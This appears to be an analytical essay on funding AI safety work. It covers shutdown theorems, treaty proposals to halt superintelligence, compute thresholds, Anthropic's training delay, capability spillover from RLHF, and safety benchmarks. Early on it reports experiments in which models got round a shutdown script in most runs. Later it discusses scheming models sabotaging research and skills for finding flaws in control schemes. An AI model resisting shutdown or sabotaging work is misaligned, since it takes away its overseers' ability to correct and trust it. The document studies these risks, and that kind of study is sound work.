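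A theory may also describe agents unlike any that companies build. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar conclude from a theorem that trained agents may be very likely to avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations. Thorstad examines this theorem, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Under that assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would have no particular tendency to leave an albino snake alone, whereas real networks generalize much better.

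Experiments on whether models resist shutdown have had mixed results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that a script would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

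These results suggest that the switch-off theorems are better suited to checking designs than to forecasting what trained models will do. The theorems identify goals that would give an agent a reason to resist being switched off. Thorstad replies that an agent that cares about human preferences would treat an urgent shutdown request as a warning that continuing is dangerous. That seems right, but people who hold the late-risk view doubt that a superintelligence would care about human preferences. A model's willingness to give up a few mathematics problems when asked is weak evidence of how a model with a great deal to gain by continuing would behave.

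Even a complete explanation of a network might not reveal whether it is safe. A commenter under Christiano's post argues that a computation's relevance to alignment depends on what people want and on the situation, and that nothing inside the model determines it. Christiano would use the estimator to answer specific questions, such as how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong. He concedes that this is far from foolproof, because an AI might take over in a way the investigation missed. An ARC researcher says the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align AI to.

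### Criteria for choosing a project

A funder should first ask what a developer could do if the project succeeded, and then which smaller result would show that the project was on track.

| Programme | What success would make possible | A result to look for next |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | building an agent with no reason to resist correction | a design that also makes the agent keep its off-switch working, at some cost to its task |
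| Embedded agency | judging when an AI can trust its successor | a definition of "what would happen if I acted differently" that avoids the $5 mistake |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | proving that an alignment method works without an exact model of the world | an efficient learner for environments much richer than today's examples |
| ARC | training against catastrophes too rare to test for | a full explanation of one small trained network |

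The definitions are worth testing before anyone pays for proofs. The funder can ask an outside theorist, or several AI systems, to look for useless or dangerous ways to satisfy each definition. ARC's loophole was simple enough that this test would probably have found it. The test costs very little, and theorists can often repair a definition that fails.

It also helps to ask which assumption would fail first as AI becomes more capable. For the shutdown reward, it is the assumption that manipulation stays difficult. For Kosoy's agents, it may be the assumption that the truth lies inside the credal set. If researchers can't name the weakest assumption in their work, their theorem is a poor basis for confidence in a system that nobody can test safely.

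The researchers should also say in advance what would make them stop. A one-year deadline is reasonable for ARC, which can check its estimates by running a network. It would be too strict for work on embedded agency, where a funder might instead ask each year whether the problems have become more precise and whether anyone outside the group has used the results.

These groups are small and need salaries more than computing power, so a modest grant can change how much work gets done. A funder with the late-risk view could therefore support several neglected programmes that make different assumptions, though neglect alone doesn't make a project good. Someone with the early-risk view has most reason to choose ARC, because its methods, if they worked, would also apply to near-human models.

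## Slowing or prohibiting the development of superintelligence

A theory of how to align superintelligence may take decades to work out, while companies may be able to build superintelligence within a few years. Governments could close some of that gap by slowing its development or banning it. The case for doing so has four steps:

1. Superintelligence would probably cause an irreversible catastrophe unless somebody first worked out how to align it.
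2. Nobody will have worked that out by the time companies can build it.
3. A developer that stops alone achieves little, because its rivals carry on.
4. Governments should therefore halt or slow development everywhere.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, all at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make this case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a draft treaty. They think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Their conclusion also depends on the claims that governments could enforce a halt and that it would do less harm than the risk it removes.

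### Which step each opponent rejects

The Internet Governance Project (IGP 2026) rejects the first step, citing its own research disputing that AI which improves its own software will become autonomous and all-powerful. That is a reason to doubt a sudden leap to superintelligence, but a superintelligence that arrived gradually could still be misaligned.

People who expect AI to do the alignment research, such as Leike, reject the second step. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not solve alignment quickly, and that building more capable ones to help would add to the danger. The 2026 experiments don't settle this, because the agents did best on problems where their results could be scored.

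Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejects the second step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the right choices can make the risks "very small", though he wants more time to make those choices.

The third step has wide support inside the companies. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would prefer that everyone held back but gains by not doing so itself. Amodei still thinks a leading company can lead its rivals to adopt safer practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz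 replies that a leading company also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence.

Amodei accepts only part of the fourth step. He wants to slow down, but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

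Much of this disagreement is about how long alignment will take. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

### What each proposal would forbid

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 is the simplest of the proposals. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that developers can do so safely. Tens of thousands of people signed it. It sets no measurable limit, so a company could sign it and still claim that its next model falls short of superintelligence.

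*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), the MIRI governance team's research agenda, proposes that governments first build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier development on demand, and use it later, once they have the political will. It leaves most of the details open and includes them in its list of about 400 research questions.

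The same team's draft treaty fills in many of those details. It measures training in *FLOP*, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. Countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training above 10²³ FLOP on existing models. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Countries would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, even if it used little computing power.

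In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes to stop developers from building AI that matches or exceeds the best humans in all three of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would still allow powerful tools that lack one of the three, such as a superhuman system for a single scientific task. He would cap the computing power used to run AI as well as to train it, because a trained model can become more dangerous when it runs faster or in more copies.

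| Proposal | What it forbids | Threshold | Checks | Violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | developing superintelligence | no number | none specified | none specified |
| MIRI agenda | frontier development and deployment during a halt | left to research | monitoring of specialised chips | left to research |
| MIRI draft treaty | large training runs and research towards superintelligence | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for existing models | chip registers, inspectors, interviews with researchers | diplomacy and sanctions, then disruption of the project |
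| Aguirre | AI with high autonomy, generality and intelligence together | caps on compute for training and running | accounting for compute, limits built into chips | strict liability for harm |

Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm it causes even if it was not careless. It would deter a company that expected to survive its mistakes, but no court could collect damages after human extinction. Reducing late-stage risk therefore depends mostly on Aguirre's caps. Under the treaty, governments could go as far as disabling a persistent violator's chips. This is more plausible against a small country than against a nuclear power, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead the agreement together.

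### Checking chips, data centres and people

A limit on training is possible to check because frontier developers need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a few companies make them. The draft treaty sets out the following sequence:

1. Governments find the existing chips by combining sales records, measurements of electricity use, intelligence and reports from whistleblowers.
2. Within 120 days, each country moves every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared facility and registers it. Large data centres can stay where they are, under private ownership.
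3. Inspectors check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. For medium-sized training runs they also examine the code and data, and confirm that the developer uses only approved methods.
4. Countries update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. Mechanisms inside the chips could later allow some of these checks to be done remotely, but Scher and colleagues expect versions that could withstand a capable state to take another two to five years to develop. The research ban is harder to verify, since a new training method may exist only in a notebook. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

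Algorithmic progress weakens any fixed limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and the treaty would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored. At full speed they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so a run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about two years. Historically, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. If that trend continued, a model that just reaches the ban today would become steadily easier to train in secret:

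| Years after the treaty begins | FLOP for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

After a little over four years, nobody would even have to report this run. Authorities could lower the thresholds, but to keep pace they would also have to shrink the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to less than one within three years, which would mean monitoring ordinary computers.

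This is why the treaty restricts research. If the restrictions slowed progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP would take about 11 years instead of four. If AI had already doubled the pace to ninefold a year, the fall would take only two. A single discovery can also offset years of slower progress. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold.

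The draft has also become dated since 2025. Scher and colleagues wanted the ban to begin before anyone built AI that could substantially automate AI research, because such AI could find more efficient algorithms during the ban. They accept that once such AI exists, governments would also have to control how people run existing models, which is more invasive. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so a treaty signed today would probably need those controls from the start.

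### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining*, the first and usually largest phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wants to improve its security and its models' alignment. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he is dissatisfied with progress by January.

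He also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay's length. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one training run while the rest of its research continues. Staff and existing models can keep designing experiments and improving methods, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. For the first few weeks, the main loss is the extra help the new model would have given. If it would have made research 6% faster than the current model does, going without it for 42 days would slow progress by about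 two and a half days.

A waiting period, though shorter, can have a larger effect because it applies to every new AI model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model for both lengths.

| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; 37 days for superintelligence |
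| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days for superintelligence |
| 15% cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research | about a year for the intelligence explosion |

All these figures come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they do not independently confirm one another. Lifland says the waiting-period estimates are very uncertain, and he suspects the model slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay.

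The estimate of two to three days also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. If the company used the six weeks to make its model weights much harder to steal, it could reduce the risk without postponing anything. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The pause is a real commercial sacrifice, but it is far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei has said would help.

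The 15% cap comes from Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Under the cap, companies would log every job on their chips and sort the jobs by purpose, and an independent auditor would check the results. In their example, a company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research moves most of that share to serving customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean expect that a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the time to negotiate something more durable.

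OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a limit based on *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models that predict text better than a set level until they could understand and monitor such models well enough. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help, but note that developers could game the measure. For example, they could train a very capable model to write without the letter Z, which would make it worse at predicting ordinary text.

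### The lawsuit and the talks with China

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about the danger, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A court could order a halt without waiting for the bills in Congress, but the order would bind only the defendants, so Chinese developers could continue.

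Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

The two governments are still far from such an agreement. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while China said in its account of the meeting that AI should always remain under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included it. None of these statements limits training. The channel for reporting AI incidents that the two countries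 announced in September is a more useful start, because the draft treaty's staged version also begins by building confidence and transparency.

Chinese observers may also doubt American companies' motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic published its June report on slowing down days after it reportedly filed to sell shares. Inspections would help because each side could check the other's chips without trusting its motives.

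### Objections to a halt

**Benefits forgone.** Amodei entered AI hoping to speed up medicine, and if he is right about what AI can do, delaying superintelligence would also delay life-saving treatments. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose an aligned superintelligence would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, an assumption that strongly favors the case against delay. Counting only people alive now, a one-year delay would still save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

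By the same measure, a 20-year halt would have to lower the risk by 15 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could not justify so long a halt even if it removed the risk completely, while someone who puts it at 90% easily could. Scher and colleagues' claim that a 10% risk is enough therefore needs further support when the halt lasts for decades. Counting future generations would support it, as would assuming that the benefits arrive more slowly. A halt would also sacrifice fewer benefits because the treaty would let people keep using existing models and would exempt safe uses such as medical technology.

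If a cautious country slows down, a careless one might take the lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that this advantage matters more as AI does more of the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that slower American progress would also slow China, because the American models its companies could copy or steal would be less capable. These are good replies for a slowdown of months, or perhaps a few years if export controls on chips hold, but they don't show that one country could safely halt for decades.

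One objection to the draft treaty is that it would concentrate power. It would create inspectors with access to every large data centre, put researchers under scrutiny, and give the United States and China vetoes. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. But Barnett and Scher themselves rate the risk of a lasting bad regime as middling under both a halt and the present light regulation. They rate a halt better on loss of control, misuse and war. A reader who worries mainly about tyranny therefore has less reason to support a halt, and good reason to insist on narrow powers for the inspectors.

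**Stockpiled hardware.** Chips may pile up during a halt. If the stock doubled every year for five years, developers would resume with 32 times as much computing power. If algorithms also improved threefold each year, the two gains together would be nearly 8,000-fold, and AI could skip several levels of capability before anyone had tested safety methods on them. Governments could reduce this danger by restricting research and raising the limits in small steps.

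They could also destroy the chips, and a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using existing AI. They accept that this shortens the warning time before a violator succeeds, and rely on strong monitoring and enforcement to compensate.

### What a pause does for early-stage risk

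A halt that began before early transformative AI existed would postpone both stages. If systems near human level were already in use, a halt on further training would instead keep the world at roughly the early stage for longer. The delay would improve safety only if people used the time to make those systems less dangerous.

For example, suppose near-human systems carry a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, and without a halt superintelligence would arrive after one year with a late-stage risk of 50%. Humanity's chance of surviving both stages would be 49.5%. If a ten-year halt left the yearly risk unchanged, the total early-stage risk would grow to almost 10%, and the halt would have to cut late-stage risk to about 45% to keep the same overall chance of survival. If better safeguards halved the yearly risk each year, the total early-stage risk would be only about 2%, and cutting late-stage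 risk to 49.5% would be enough. Someone who wants a long halt therefore also has a strong reason to fund control and monitoring of existing models.

Someone concerned about the risks of early transformative AI should look first at what a pause allows a company's staff to do with a new model. A waiting period gives evaluators time to test the model before it helps build its successor, whereas a ban on public release alone would not restrict internal use. If only one careful developer stops and a less careful rival takes the lead, the danger shifts to the rival. A pause just before handover can avoid this if it is shorter than the developer's lead.

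The tools for enforcing a halt are worth building before anyone agrees to one. Chip registers, audited records of compute use and tamper-resistant chips would let governments enforce a waiting period now and a ban later. Tamper-resistant chips need years of development, so if funders wait for political support before starting, the chips may not be ready when governments want to act.

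## Weighing the help that safety research gives to capabilities

A halt would give safety researchers more time, but some of their own work leaves them less by making AI more capable. AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities* advises researchers to watch for this *capability spillover* and to choose work that improves safety more than it improves AI's general capabilities. Following this advice can mean giving up useful safety work, so a funder needs to estimate roughly how large the spillover is and decide how much to accept.

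### How the help gets through

Some safety methods make models more useful. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models on human feedback, and a version with 1.3 billion weights performed as well as an ordinary model with 175 billion. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, written soon after the release, recommended the work even to people who cared only about capabilities.

Published insights can also spread far beyond their first use. Adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt began as a trick for drawing out abilities that a model already had. According to *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, it worked on a wide range of tasks and led to new ways of training models. A safety team that published an equally simple trick could not control who used it.

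Laboratories also gain talent and prestige from safety research. Christiano thinks people worried about safety did the most harm by helping to train large language models, not through their safety methods. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes companies that present gains in capability as progress on safety to look responsible, and researchers who do the same to win grants.

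Finally, safety research can remove a reason not to deploy a system. *When is AI safety research harmful?* gives the example of a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies, which no company could sell until somebody fixed the fault. Developers may also hold back a system because they fear it is too dangerous. Suppose a company's leaders would accept a 5% risk of catastrophe, and safety research cuts the risk of deploying their new system from 8% to 4%. They now deploy a system they would otherwise have held back, so the risk from it rises from zero to 4%. If they had been reckless enough to deploy it at 8%, the same research would have halved the risk.

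*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of catastrophe) makes almost the opposite complaint. It argues that without regulation, only cautious companies adopt new safeguards, which slow them down and let reckless rivals take the lead. A method that makes models more useful shouldn't have this effect, because reckless companies will want it too. The complaint applies to safeguards that put their users at a disadvantage, such as slow human review, and the remedy for those is a rule that binds every company.

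### Training from human feedback

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one people will prefer, and the first model learns to give answers that the second rates highly. Christiano led early work on the method at OpenAI, as a step towards supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to judge. RLHF became a standard part of building chatbots, including ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

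Two months later, Christiano defended the work against the charge that it had done more harm than good. He argued that researchers would struggle to study deeper failures until somebody had built the simple version, and that more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other, use much of the same machinery. He thought the method had added little to companies' revenue so far, because training models to imitate good answers achieved almost as much, and that somebody else would have developed it by the time it mattered commercially. He also expected that keeping AI less useful would mostly delay progress until a later, more sudden jump, leaving people less time to study systems that were close to being dangerous.

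Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and compared ChatGPT's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also worried that it had started a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved too, and that much of the excitement came from a convenient chat window that anyone could use.

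Habryka's and Christiano's views were closer than they sounded. Habryka estimated that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks. Christiano estimated that his own contribution was a matter of days.

A possible test came in February 2023, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot insulted and threatened users. Some observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took its behaviour as evidence that the alternatives to RLHF were not good enough to sell. Christiano thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that better models trained by imitation did not. The episode couldn't settle the dispute as long as the claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was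 a guess.

Both men were estimating the effect of a product launch. OpenAI could have done the research and released the chatbot later, or less widely, so critics of the acceleration have at least as much reason to object to the launch as to the method.

Another forum contributor estimated the spillover from safety research as a whole. If there is one safety researcher for every ten AI researchers, and safety researchers advance capabilities a tenth as much as they would by working on capabilities directly, they speed up capabilities by about 1%. If speeding up capabilities by a month does ten times as much harm as speeding up safety by a month does good, the harm is about a tenth of the benefit. All three inputs are guesses, and projects differ widely from the average. RLHF, for example, probably advanced capabilities far more than a typical safety project.

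### What safety benchmarks measure

A project can also look like safety progress when all it has done is make a model more capable. Ren and colleagues tested how easily this could happen:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning.
2. They combined these into one capability score per model, choosing the combination that captured as much of the variation between models as possible. It captured about 71%.
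3. They compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, counting a higher score as safer. A correlation of 100% means identical rankings and −100% means reversed ones.

| What counts as safe | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
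| avoiding social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| resisting jailbreaks written by another AI | TAP | −42.8% |
| not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

The average correlation between capability tests was 67.5%, so the first three benchmarks tracked general capability about as closely as another capability test would. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied had this problem. They advise researchers to report every new benchmark's correlation with general capability, and to work on faults that more computing power won't fix.

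These correlations are only indirect evidence about spillover. They suggest that a more capable model will score better on TruthfulQA, but not that work on TruthfulQA makes a model more capable. Someone could teach a model the right answers to all 817 questions without improving anything else. Funding work on TruthfulQA may bring little safety benefit, though, because the next model would probably have brought much of the improvement anyway.

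In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Benchmarks for ethics and bias still tracked capability more closely than they tracked other benchmarks with the same label. In one common bias test, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, but a model may miss it through poor reasoning as easily as through prejudice. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, or refuse harmless ones, did measure something distinct from capability. These patterns held for models from before and after October 2024.

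Results for AI agents are less settled. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that models with more knowledge completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). With 40 models instead of 21, the negative correlation weakened to −0.16, though the change could be due to chance. One of their two measures of knowledge was GPQA, a set of hard science questions that its creators had offered as a tool for safety research. Ren and colleagues had already found that GPQA behaved like a capability test.

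*PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general ability and their avoidance of dangerous actions. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the most capable models often had lower safety scores. These studies suggest that as models become more capable, their scores tend to improve on tests of what they know about good behaviour, but often not on tests of how they behave. Research on behaviour is therefore less likely to duplicate what companies will achieve anyway.

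### A break-even rule

Some projects make the early stage safer but the late stage more dangerous, for instance by bringing superintelligence closer. Let a be the amount by which a project raises the log-odds of surviving the early stage, and b the amount by which it lowers those of surviving the late stage. In the two-stage model, a small change in either log-odds matters in proportion to the risk remaining at that stage. The project therefore improves humanity's overall chances if

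b/a < early-stage risk / late-stage risk

If the early-stage risk is 10% and the late-stage risk is 50%, the harm must stay below a fifth of the benefit. If the early-stage risk is 25% and the late-stage risk is 10%, the harm can be up to two and a half times the benefit. A project whose harm is half its benefit is acceptable under the second pair of estimates but not the first, so people from the two camps can agree about the project's effects and still disagree about funding it.

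The dispute over RLHF shows how much this matters. Suppose an extra year before superintelligence would raise the log-odds of surviving it by 0.5 (an invented figure), enough to turn a 50% chance into 62%. The table uses the highest estimate from each side, attributes the whole effect of ChatGPT's release to RLHF, and shows how low RLHF would have to bring early-stage risk to make up for the lost time. These changes are too large for the simple rule, so the table uses the full two-stage calculation.

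| Time lost | Risks of 10% early and 50% late | Risks of 25% early and 10% late |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks (Christiano) | from 10% to 8.2% | from 25% to 24.7% |
| 16 weeks (Habryka) | from 10% to 2.5% | from 25% to 23.8% |

On the late-risk figures, a loss of 16 weeks means RLHF would have to remove three quarters of early-stage risk, which is a large reduction for one method. RLHF would need to make only a small improvement on the early-risk figures, even using Habryka's estimate. The number of weeks lost therefore matters mainly to people who expect most of the danger to come late.

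Faster progress also leaves less time to prepare for early transformative AI, so a must be the benefit minus this loss. Any lasting help with superintelligence reduces b. If that help outweighs the lost time, b is negative and the project passes whatever the levels of the two risks.

### Getting useful research out of AI systems

Tools for getting research out of AI systems are a hard case, because companies can use the research to build superintelligence as well as to align it. Shlegeris wants more work on such tools. A commenter under Wentworth's essay told him that if companies use them equally for both purposes, alignment research will not catch up with capabilities research and might even fall further behind.

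Shlegeris answered that the objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options as AI research accelerates, though he added that this didn't make it wrong. He still thought it a good bet to develop methods that let companies get more use from AI at a given level of safety. The commenter still objected that if scheming is what makes early AI useless for research, solving it gives companies more reason to build smarter systems. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) offers some support for this, suggesting that alignment problems may slow capabilities because people can't make good use of systems they can't control.

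Greenblatt answered by separating getting work out of schemers that might sabotage it from getting work out of honest models whose results are hard to check. Tools for handling schemers speed up capabilities research only to the extent that schemers would otherwise have sabotaged it. Lifland suggested that schemers would be more likely to hold back on safety research, partly because capabilities research has clearer measures of success. Another commenter doubted this, because a scheming AI might also have reason to obstruct capabilities research, for fear that a more powerful successor would wipe it out.

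Under the break-even rule, the answer depends on what schemers would do. If they would sabotage only safety research, b is close to zero and both camps should want the tools. If they would sabotage both kinds of research equally, the tools speed up both, and someone who puts the early risk at 10% and the late risk at 50% should want them only if the early benefit is more than five times the late harm. Current models give little guidance, since AISI's tests found no confirmed sabotage.

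The case for honest models is stronger. If safety research lags because safety is hard to measure, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) also suggests, honest models should help safety more than capabilities, because they offer a better way to check research that has no score. A tool that only helps agents run experiments faster doesn't have this advantage.

### Choosing topics that spill over less

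*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* doubts that people can make AI better at alignment research without also making it better at capabilities research. Current models are weak at work that nobody can check, which limits both. The essay also suggests that trust may be a bigger obstacle than skill, and that work on trust, such as stopping models from recognising tests, carries less risk.

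A commenter who builds datasets for improving AI's philosophical reasoning disagreed. Teaching models Ainu, a language with very few living speakers, could make them far better at debating ethics in Ainu without making them better at debating ethics in general. Similarly, some of what models gain from philosophy data may not carry over to other tasks. Capabilities researchers often told the commenter that a proposed philosophy dataset was too far from commercial tasks to help them much. The commenter was more worried about skills that would help an AI take over and that companies aren't trying to teach, such as finding flaws in control schemes. An outsider could make a large difference to those skills because nobody else is trying to improve them.

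This reply works better for datasets than for training techniques. A set of well-judged philosophical arguments mostly teaches a model philosophy, while a new way to train models without a clear score could work in many fields. The essay warns that a company might see such a technique succeed and apply it everywhere. A funder worried about superintelligence could pay for the dataset but ask for much stronger evidence of benefit before paying for the technique.

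### Deciding what to publish

Publishing a method helps other developers only until they would have found it themselves. If the method makes AI research 2% faster and others would have found it within six months, publishing it brings later systems forward by less than four days. A method that makes research 20% faster would bring them forward by about five weeks. Delaying publication is therefore worth considering for the rare large advance, but it gains very little for most safety papers.

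Secrecy has a downside even when the reason for it is good. In one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, models judge whether records of agents' behaviour are unsafe. By running the official code, they found that a program answering "unsafe" every time would outscore five of 21 real models. They also corrected a mistake of their own, an apparent trade-off between two benchmarks (a correlation of −0.64 across seven models) that vanished when they tested 18. A company that kept its tests private might have gone on relying on results like these. Desai and colleagues released their models' answers and scores, so anyone can easily compare a new benchmark with the old ones.

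Outsiders also have to trust an author's reasons for restricting publication. Readers can't tell, for example, how much of the METR evidence that Anthropic redacted would have helped other developers. A company can sincerely worry about spillover and also find it convenient to withhold embarrassing information.

Researchers can often publish a model's failure rate, how they tested it and whether the remedy worked, while withholding for a few months the details that would help a rival train a better model. An outside reviewer should see everything during the delay. A funder could write the longest permitted delay and the reviewer's name into the grant, so that the researchers don't make these choices after seeing the results.

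## Checking whether what is easy to study has shaped the risk estimate

Every budget so far starts from two estimates of risk, and the people who supply them usually work on only one of the two stages. Researchers can experiment on near-human models but not on superintelligence. A dollar may therefore achieve more when spent on near-human models, which may be a good reason to fund that work, but being easier to study isn't evidence that they are more dangerous. *Tractability bias* is the error of raising one's estimate of a danger because it is easier to work on.

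Because of this bias, early work gets credit for the same advantage twice. Suppose the remaining risk is 10% at the early stage and 50% at the late stage, and early work is three times as tractable as late work. Under the split rule, early work should get 37.5% of the money. If ease of study has also tripled the perceived early risk, to 30%, the same rule gives early work 64%.

If the whole world followed the mistaken split, the loss would be roughly the same as throwing away 14% of all safety money. A small foundation could lose proportionally more. If everyone else's money is evenly divided, the foundation would do the most good by giving everything to late work. If it relied on the mistaken figures, it would give everything to early work instead and lose about two fifths of the good it could have done.

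Tractability can be a good reason to lower a risk estimate, but not to raise it. If a problem is easy to fix, somebody will probably fix it, so less risk remains. Wentworth relies on this reasoning when he expects scheming in early systems to be either unlikely or easy to deal with.

### How ease could turn into belief

Wentworth compares most safety researchers to the drunk in an old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months studying how to get a model to reveal what it knows, learns why this is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate between AI systems and gets some small results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. It is very hard to measure whether Bob's work helps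 humanity survive, but easy to see that he has produced something.

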